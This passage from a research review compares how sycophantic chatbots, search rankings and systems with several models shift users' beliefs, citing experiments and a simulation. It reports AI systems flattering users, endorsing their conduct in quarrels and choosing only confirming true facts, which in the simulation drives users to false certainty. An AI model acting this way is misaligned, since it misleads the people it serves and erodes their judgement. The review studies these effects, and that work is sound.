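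### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed things that users had done or planned to do, then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

The best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The paper's figures indicate that this is a difference in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took the natural reading, that a model is 49 per cent more likely than a person to affirm an action. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time. The paper gives 48 per cent for models, but this is the increase over that baseline, so the models' rate was about 87 per cent, more than twice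 the human rate. A relative increase of 48 per cent would have brought it only to 58 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues also compared models with people on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They kept only posts on which the community had said yes, so the human rate of endorsement was zero and a percentage increase over it can't be calculated. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

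Even so, 87 per cent overstates how often a user would meet open approval, because the rate covers only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. On the requests for advice, the typical model gave about 885 such replies to 3,027 questions. According to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, the human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columns, both of which might well have been less kind than a friend.

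In two of the three experiments, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a Reddit dilemma and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with an approving or a critical chatbot. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the average rating after approval minus the average after criticism.

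| Experiment | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like wording | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The replies also affected what people wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who received a critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who received an approving one. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI rather than a human had written it, but it affected their judgement just as much.

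### What each chatbot was compared with

Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers over whether sycophantic chatbots harden or soften people's views comes from their different comparison groups.

| Study | Comparison group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Frantzi and colleagues | people who recorded their own views | opinion on feminism |
| Shu and colleagues | readers of Wikipedia | opinions on strikes and school curricula |
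| Conlon and Schwardmann | people who decided without a chat | choices, mostly with money at stake |
| Cheng and colleagues | people who met a critical reply | feeling in the right, willingness to repair |

Cheng and colleagues had no group that went without advice, and no neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live conversations, people's average rating of how far they were in the right was about 4.2 after criticism and 5.2 after approval. Without a baseline, we can't tell how much of this difference came from approval raising the ratings and how much from criticism lowering them by making people humbler. The sycophantic chatbot caused the whole difference if people who had talked to nobody would have averaged 4.2, and none of it if they would have averaged 5.2.

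In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the more sycophantic chatbot left the two groups 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one did. If they had compared only those two chatbots and left out the people who had no chat, they too would have reported that sycophancy polarises people. Both papers find that more sycophancy means more reinforcement, but only Conlon and Schwardmann could check whether an ordinary chatbot reinforces people's leanings compared with no chatbot at all.

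A small experiment gives some reason to think that much of the difference between the effects of critical and supportive chatbots comes from the criticism. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 33 per cent for one that reinforced their view and 31 per cent for a balanced one. With 83 participants, only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. Still, if a reinforcing chatbot has nearly the same effect as a balanced one, comparing it only with an opposing chatbot would make its effect look large.

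The choice of comparison also explains why findings differ on what users like. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment trusted the approving chatbot more than the critical one and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may well prefer agreement to criticism but not want more agreement than chatbots already give.

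The outcomes differ too, and this part of the conflict is harder to explain away. A chatbot can tell an investor something she doesn't know about shares, but when a user describes a quarrel with her sister, it has only her side of the story and cannot supply the sister's reasons. It can ask about them, but Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than critical ones did. A user also risks little by deciding she was right all along, whereas a bad investment in the experiment lost money.

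Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, which counts against the idea that chatbots reinforce people's views whenever a question is moral. But their moral tasks mostly involved small sums of money and strangers, and they accept that the effect could reverse on topics closer to a person's identity.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people and four models. Participants gave their views on a political subject such as gun control, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to validate their beliefs, or one instructed to challenge them (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, the ordinary chatbots had no effect on attitudes, while the validating and challenging ones sometimes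 did. This evidence suggests that reinforcing political views takes more sycophancy than a standard model shows in one short conversation.

### Flattery and the choice of evidence

Whether sycophancy changes users' beliefs depends on how researchers define it. They have used the term for praising the user, agreeing with her, and selecting facts that suit her.

Frantzi and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge from each transcript whether GPT-4o had protected the user's opinion from any real challenge. Gemini judged that it had in 98 per cent of the conversations with no assigned position and in about 87 per cent of the others. But these sycophantic conversations moved users' opinions no differently from the rest. The estimated difference was −0.05 points, well within the range of chance.

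This evidence is weaker than it looks because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not labeled sycophantic, and perhaps three of those came from the version with no assigned position. The margin of error on the difference runs from about −0.5 to +0.4, which is wide enough to include an effect as large as the default shift. The researchers also did not control which conversations were sycophantic, so other differences between the conversations could mask a real effect.

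People in sycophantic conversations thought the model agreed with them more, enjoyed the exchange more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions moved no further than those of people in non-sycophantic conversations. Asking users how persuasive a chatbot was is therefore a poor way to find out whether it influenced them.

Better evidence comes from experiments that varied flattery and content separately. Cheng and colleagues wrote approving and critical replies in both a warm style and a machine-like one, and the style did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to reconcile. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of arguments on the user's side predicted the effect on choices better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it worst.

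Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle experiment supports the same conclusion. Besides the ordinary version of GPT-5.1 and the fixed list of random examples, they tested versions with other instructions. The table gives the share of people who found the rule.

| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |
| Chose examples that fitted the user's guess | 8.4% |
| Praised the user enthusiastically | 11.8% |
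| Chose examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Gave random examples | 29.5% |

The ordinary version of GPT-5.1 did statistically equivalent harm to a version told to flatter users by confirming their guesses, so the ordinary version seems to have picked confirming examples without being told to. This is the clearest case in these studies of a model reinforcing users' beliefs by default, and the chatbot was the user's only source of evidence in the task.

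The experiments suggest that flattery affects how much people like a chatbot, while their beliefs depend on which evidence it presents. Removing every compliment could therefore leave most of the chatbot's influence on users' beliefs in place.

### How true facts lead to false certainty

Chandra and colleagues wrote their simulation to explain the worst outcomes, how people become convinced of something bizarre after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. One such person was Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks and came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. A support group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, but they are too few and too unsystematically collected to show how common the problem is.

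In the simulation, even an ideal reasoner who reads only true facts can become certain of something false. Suppose that cash grants do not reduce work, and that a user starts out 50 per cent confident that they do. Any single fact about grants points towards the truth with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4. The user knows this, and believes that the chatbot picks its facts at random. Each misleading fact therefore multiplies her odds in favour of the falsehood by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, so three in a row raise her confidence in it from 50 per cent to 60, then 69, then 77. Each fact that points towards the truth cancels the effect of one misleading fact.

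In each round, the chatbot has two facts to choose from. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, so it misleads the user 40 per cent of the time whatever she believes, and in the long run she learns the truth.

A sycophantic chatbot that may report only true facts waits to hear her opinion. If she says that grants reduce work, it can back her up unless both facts point the other way, so she reads a misleading fact with probability 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent. If she says that they do not, she reads one only when both facts are misleading, with probability 0.4², or 16 per cent. She voices each opinion as often as she believes it. If p is her belief in the falsehood, then

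P(misleading fact) = 0.64p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48p

At 50 per cent this comes to 0.40, the same as with the impartial chatbot, but it passes one half when her belief reaches about 71 per cent. The facts tend to move her back towards the truth below that level and further from it above. Three misleading facts in a row are enough to take her past it. After that, she is likely to grow steadily more certain of something false, even though every statement she reads is true.

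When warned about sycophancy, the simulated user estimates how sycophantic the chatbot is during the conversation. If the chatbot invents facts, the user detects frequent sycophancy, and false certainty becomes less common once more than half of the replies are sycophantic. If the chatbot only selects true facts, sycophancy is harder to detect, and false certainty keeps becoming more common as sycophancy increases. Torres also eventually suspected that his chatbot was flattering him, but he kept talking to it.

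The result depends on the assumptions that the user has no other source of information, states an opinion in every round, never asks for the case against it, and receives new and independent evidence each time for up to 100 rounds. Someone who talks to a colleague or reads a newspaper between rounds gets facts that no one has selected to suit her, and these would tend to counter the effect.

How often models are sycophantic also matters. Chandra and colleagues cite Fanous and others as evidence that real models are sycophantic in 50 to 70 per cent of replies. Batista and Griffiths report from the same work that models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 14.7 per cent of cases. If only those cases count as sycophancy, false certainty is rare in the simulation at realistic rates of sycophancy, though still more frequent than with an impartial chatbot.

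Chandra and colleagues' simulation shows that careful reasoning is not a sufficient defence. They also say that their ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well real people could resist, but this doesn't quite follow. A person who stubbornly ignores the chatbot, or who gets bored and stops after three rounds, reasons less well than the simulated user but is safer.

The simulation results do not contradict Conlon and Schwardmann. Their participants had only one conversation of a few minutes about each decision, and 38 per cent of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised still went against the participant's leaning. By contrast, the simulated user who states a false opinion gets no opposing fact if a supporting one is available, and the conversation goes on long enough for small biases to accumulate.

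### Which influences appear by default

The default effect is small compared with that of deliberate persuasion. It was 3.7 per cent of the scale on feminism and 2.5 per cent in the history summaries. In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, models instructed to persuade moved British adults by an average of 9.4 points out of 100. The topics and methods differ too much for an exact ratio, but between a quarter and two-fifths of the deliberate effect seems a fair guess for GPT-4o. Both default effects were in a liberal direction. Nobody has yet run either experiment on a model whose answers lean the other way, which would be the best test of whether readers were following the slant of the model's answers.

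On practical decisions, the default influence draws people towards the middle, mostly because they learn something, and has no political direction. Where there is a correct answer, it brings them nearer to it. The gap between the two groups narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though clearly in only ten. Only one task, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed any real evidence that the gap widened, and chance alone could easily produce one such result among 30 tasks.

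Reinforcement depends much more on the circumstances. It appeared by default in the number puzzle, where people had no evidence except what the chatbot showed them. It did not appear in investment or tax decisions, and apparently not in short conversations about gun control. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's eight-week experiment also suggests that users seldom raise a given political subject, whereas people often talk to chatbots about their quarrels.

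Each of these chatbots wrote its replies with a single generative component. Some moved people to the left, some drew them together, and some made them surer of a wrong answer, so this shared design cannot determine the direction of the effect. The evidence supports the architecture view's weakest claim, that ordinary use has some effect. The most worrying case, in which people take a real quarrel to an ordinary chatbot, is the least settled because none of these studies compared such people with people who had talked to no one.

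## Whether systems with several components influence users less

Nearly all the chatbots in these experiments write their replies with a single generative component, so comparing them cannot show what that component contributes. If the architecture view is right about how much having a single component matters, a system that writes nothing, or one with several parts that can disagree, should influence its users less than an ordinary chatbot. Search engines, which traditionally only choose and rank pages, are the oldest test of this.

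### Rankings that change votes

Epstein's *America's Digital Shield* (2023), testimony to the United States Senate, reprints five experiments that he and Ronald Robertson published in 2015. In them, 4,556 undecided voters each read short biographies of the candidates in an election, chose one, researched the candidates for up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine, and chose again. Within each experiment, everyone could open the same pages, and only the order of the search results varied.

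The largest American experiment had 2,100 participants and used the 2010 Australian election, which they knew very little about. The table shows how many of the 700 people in each group chose Julia Gillard over Tony Abbott.

| Candidate the ranking favoured | Chose Gillard before | Chose Gillard after | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillard | 317 | 489 | +24.6 |
| Abbott | 316 | 228 | −12.6 |
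| Neither | 333 | 377 | +6.3 |

Epstein and Robertson summarise this result as a "vote manipulation power" of 37.1 per cent. They add the votes each candidate gained from a favourable ranking (172 for Gillard and 88 for Abbott) and divide by the 701 votes the two had in those groups at the start. Zweig objects in *Watching the watchers* that adding the two gains exaggerates what a manipulator could achieve, because no search engine can favour both rivals at once. Zweig also points out that the calculation leaves out the control group. Subtracting that group's shift towards Gillard leaves a gain from a favourable ranking of about 18 percentage points for Gillard and 19 for Abbott.

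The effect was much smaller among people who knew the candidates. During India's 2014 general election, the same measure was 10.6 per cent among 2,150 voters choosing between three well-known politicians. Zweig calculates that each ranking moved between 2 and 4 per cent of voters. The more famous figure of 20 per cent leaves out people who turned against the favoured candidate, and another of 80 per cent comes from a single subgroup. Zweig compares searching for such subgroups to throwing a die until a run of sixes turns up.

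Even the smaller figures show that a system can shift opinion in whichever direction its ranking favours, without writing anything. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) replicated the effect with 3,600 people in 39 countries. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all* (Epstein and Li, 2024) found it among people without strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of homosexuality. Epstein and Li conclude that search algorithms will "inevitably" alter what billions of people think, even if nobody interferes with the algorithms. The architecture view makes a very similar claim about chatbots.

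Rankings might influence people because they give more weight to what they read first, or because they mostly read pages from the side ranked at the top. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues tested the first explanation in *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021). They showed people ten results on a question such as whether zoos should exist, with as many for as against, and varied how strongly the order favoured one side. Most participants changed their attitudes, but the order did not affect the change. An exploratory analysis suggested that people tended to adopt the majority view among the pages they examined. In Epstein and Robertson's largest American experiment, most results on the first page favoured one candidate, so participants who stopped there read mainly one side.

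This fits the experiments in which flattery mattered less than the evidence a chatbot presented. A ranked list can also control which evidence people see, although they still choose what to open.

A single prominent answer may have an additional effect. In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) studied the highlighted extract that search engines often place above their other results. Their 182 participants had no strong views on the topic, for example whether pupils should wear uniforms. The extracts came from existing web pages, and the results page was balanced overall. Participants still moved towards the position in the extract and often adopted its reasoning. Proponents of the architecture view may therefore be right to worry about users getting one answer in one voice, but a search engine can create the same problem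 by highlighting a paragraph that a person wrote.

### Asking a chatbot or searching the web

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They randomly assigned 1,147 people in the United Kingdom to do the same research task with either a chatbot or a search engine. Each participant rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of these topics, and rated the statements again. The chatbot users had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model.

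Researching statements with chatbots or search made people believe true ones more and false ones less, and the two tools worked about equally well. The gap between belief in true and false statements widened by 0.26 on the researchers' scale, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. The margin of error on that difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective.

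Doing research also moved people towards progressive statements and away from conservative ones, again by almost the same amount with either tool. Two other experiments found a liberal drift with GPT-4o, but we cannot tell from a control group that does no research whether such a drift comes from the chatbot or from information that people would also have found by searching.

In a separate trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic and found no difference from the ordinary version. This result may not conflict with the large persuasive effects in other studies, because the outcome was poorly suited to detecting them. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so its effects in opposite directions would largely cancel out in an average. A sycophantic version could strengthen both true and false beliefs without changing the average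 gap between them. The trial gives some reassurance about overall accuracy but provides little evidence about how far individual users' beliefs moved.

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey also found little difference between ChatGPT and Google Search. People in two nationally representative American samples answered questions about crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, Google Search or no help. Those with ChatGPT learned more than those without help, but mostly no more than those with Google. ChatGPT users did have a better understanding of the material they had researched.

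People used a chatbot and an ordinary search page differently, although the two had similar effects on belief. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber*, asked Americans to research a controversial topic, such as student debt relief, and write a short essay. For each topic, the researchers collected 47 documents, with similar numbers for and against. Some participants searched these documents through an ordinary results page. Others asked a chatbot that retrieved passages from the same documents and summarised them, with or without links to the sources. In a second experiment, the researchers added chatbots whose documents and instructions they had slanted towards or against the user's own view.

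The table's middle column gives the percentage of a person's queries that favoured her existing view, minus the percentage that went against it. The last column shows how much further she moved towards that view on a six-point scale.

| System | Lean in the queries | Change in attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| Balanced chatbot | 15.0 | 0.08 |
| Balanced chatbot with links | 16.2 | −0.08 |
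| Chatbot slanted towards the user's view | 42.9 | 0.27 |
| Chatbot slanted against the user's view | 12.3 | 0.08 |

People asked the balanced chatbots more one-sided questions than they typed into the search box, but their attitudes did not change and their essays were no more one-sided. However, when they later rated two new articles, they agreed with the one on their own side about 1.8 points more than the opposing one on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points after web search. This is a warning sign, but each group had about 40 people, who rated the articles only once, after the search.

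Sharma and colleagues suggest that a conversational format encourages people to express opinions as they would to another person. One participant opened a question about student debt by calling American college "disgusting overpriced and greedy". Models tend to agree more with a stated conviction than with a neutral question, so expressing opinions this way could make their replies more sycophantic. Balanced documents and neutral instructions may have prevented that in the study. When the researchers slanted both towards the user's views, the lean in people's queries nearly tripled. Their attitudes also moved slightly further towards the side they already favoured, though this shift narrowly missed statistical significance.

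The distinction between chatbots and search engines is also becoming less clear. Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots without web access to searches without AI, but many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their links, and many chatbots search the web. A user of either may read both generated text and pages written by people in one session.

### Adding sources, critics and other models

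Developers can keep the generative component and add others that check it or compete with it. The argument that influence is unavoidable depends on the assumptions that one component writes everything the user reads, that readers believe some of it, and that nothing independent can correct it. Each added component casts doubt on at least one of these assumptions.

| Added part | Assumption it challenges | Evidence from users |
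|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | one component writes everything; nothing can correct it | no difference in attitudes with a balanced chatbot |
| Access to an official document | nothing can correct the reply | better knowledge, but no test without the document |
| Critic role inside the model | nothing can correct the reply | none |
| Separate model that checks for slant | nothing can correct the reply | none |
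| Several models with different views | one component writes everything | none with answers side by side |
| Warning before the conversation | readers believe what they read | some protection from persuasion |

Links had no detectable effect in Sharma and colleagues' first experiment. This may be partly because a link gives an independent account only to people who open it, and even they read mostly the model's summary. The documents were also balanced and the chatbot had neutral instructions, so there was little slant for people to discover through the links. In the second experiment, about half of the people with slanted chatbots had links, but the researchers combine the results with and without links, so it is unclear whether links helped anyone resist the slant.

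Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested retrieval with voters before California's November 2024 referendums. Some participants used BallotBot, a chatbot with access to the official voter guide, and others used an ordinary digital voter guide. The chatbot's users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. This is good evidence that a generative component can help people understand material written by others. The study doesn't show how much the official material constrained the chatbot's answers, since no participants used a version without it.

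Cabitza and Colombo describe a hypothetical clinical system that would constrain a model much more, by displaying the guideline separately and marking any conflict with the summary. No user experiment reviewed here tests whether such a display changes what people believe.

The same model can both write an answer and criticise it. In *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues instructed six models to draft an answer, criticise it using legal, ethical or psychological principles, and then write a final version. The method raised scores on a test of truthfulness by 6.12 per cent but lowered them by 6.10 per cent on a test of bias, because the models switched to neutral conclusions even when the context supported their original ones. A critic can therefore introduce its own slant. This critic also isn't independent of the writer, because the same weights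 produce the draft and the criticism. Li-Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models often miss errors in their own text that they catch in someone else's.

Separating a system's components may reduce its influence on users. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, rewriting the user's opinion as a question reduced sycophancy about twice as much when a separate model did the rewriting. But neither those tests nor the ones by Li-Chen and colleagues involved human readers, so they cannot show that a separate component reduces influence on beliefs.

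In the best evidence from users, a second component made the system more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a reward model to choose among an open model's draft replies, and it had this effect because they had trained it to pick persuasive ones. A reward model trained differently could favour balanced replies, so having two components does not by itself make influence smaller or larger.

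Several models could, in principle, balance one another. Suppose that each model's slant is the sum of a part that all models share, c, and a part of its own that varies independently between models with standard deviation s. If a reader gives n models equal weight, the typical size of their combined slant is

√(c² + s² / n)

If the models share a slant of c = 4 points and the slant specific to each is s = 3 points, one model has a typical slant of 5 points and ten models together have a typical slant of about 4.1. Adding more models would never bring it below 4. If the models learned from similar text and similar ratings, most of their slant may be shared, and consulting more of them would reduce it only slightly.

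The closest experiment with users is *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026). Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, then checked four with a chatbot of one political leaning and four with a chatbot of the opposite leaning. Both chatbots could search the web. This design can show whether people respond differently to a chatbot that shares their politics, but not whether two opposing chatbots would cancel each other's influence, because participants checked each headline with only one of them.

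A warning can reduce a model's influence without changing the model. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes studies in which people talked to a model that tried to change their beliefs. Some of them first saw a general warning, which gave them some protection. In one study, another group was also told the model's specific motives. The protection fits the Bayesian calculation in which a reader who knows about a slant can allow for it.

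Noticing a slant may not be enough to resist it. In Epstein and Robertson's largest American experiment, the 120 people who noticed the biased ranking moved at least as far towards the favoured candidate as those who did not. But they were a small group and may have differed from the others in ways that made them easier to sway.

### Several perspectives inside one model

Counting components is harder than it looks, because a single model can produce something like a debate. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant made from the same base model. Both models received 8,262 problems, and another language model labelled the reasoning text.

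After allowing for length, R1's text was 34.5 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain questions followed by answers, 21.3 points more likely to switch to another viewpoint, and 19.1 points more likely to reconcile conflicting viewpoints. On a chemistry problem, R1's text repeatedly included objections to its own earlier steps, while V3 did not correct itself and reached a wrong answer.

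The difference comes from training, since the two models share an architecture. Kim and colleagues also rewarded base models only for correct answers in the right format, and the models' output began to include self-questioning and shifts in viewpoint, even though the researchers gave them no examples of dialogue. A smaller version of R1 became more accurate when the researchers strengthened an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise in conversation.

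These results weaken the assumption that one generative component must follow a single line of thought. But simulated perspectives are less independent than separate people or differently trained models, because the same weights produce all of them and the same mistake may appear in each. The problems also came from tests of reasoning, so a model that simulates a debate about chemistry might still present only one side of a dispute about cash grants.

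Even if the reasoning is balanced, the final answer may leave the disagreement out. A user who sees only that answer cannot tell that the reasoning included opposing views. Kim and colleagues did not measure users' beliefs, so it remains unknown whether internal debate makes a model less influential. Internal debate might well make a model's answers more persuasive by making them more accurate.

### The part that has the last word

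A defender of the architecture view can reply that adding components moves the source of influence without removing it, since some component must still write or arrange what the user sees. If three models answer a question, a fourth may summarise their answers, and if none does, a program must still decide which answer comes first.

The reply is strongest when the last component is a summariser. Esposito, in *Answer engines and other communication partners*, distinguishes communicating *through* a search engine with the people who wrote the pages from communicating *with* a language model that composes a single tailored answer. A user who sees only a summary of three models' answers is communicating in the second way. She cannot compare the three answers, and the summariser may omit the point on which they disagree.

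But writing a summary is very different from arranging texts the user can read herself. If arranging texts is enough to make influence unavoidable, the argument no longer depends on the generative component.

The last part can also follow a rule that favours neither side. Suppose one model writes the case for cash grants, another writes the case against, and a program shows both in random order. If coming first gives a text an advantage of 2 points, the order moves half of the users 2 points towards cash grants and the other half 2 points away from them. The order still affects individuals, but its average effect is zero. If one side has the better text, that advantage would remain.

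To test whether a single model influences users more than several models do, researchers would need to give different groups the same evidence in different forms. One group would read one model's summary, another would read opposing summaries by two models, and a third would read the original documents. A control group would read about something else. None of these studies makes that comparison. Sharma and colleagues came closest by giving web searchers and chatbot users the same balanced documents, and neither group's attitudes changed by more than a tenth of a point on average.
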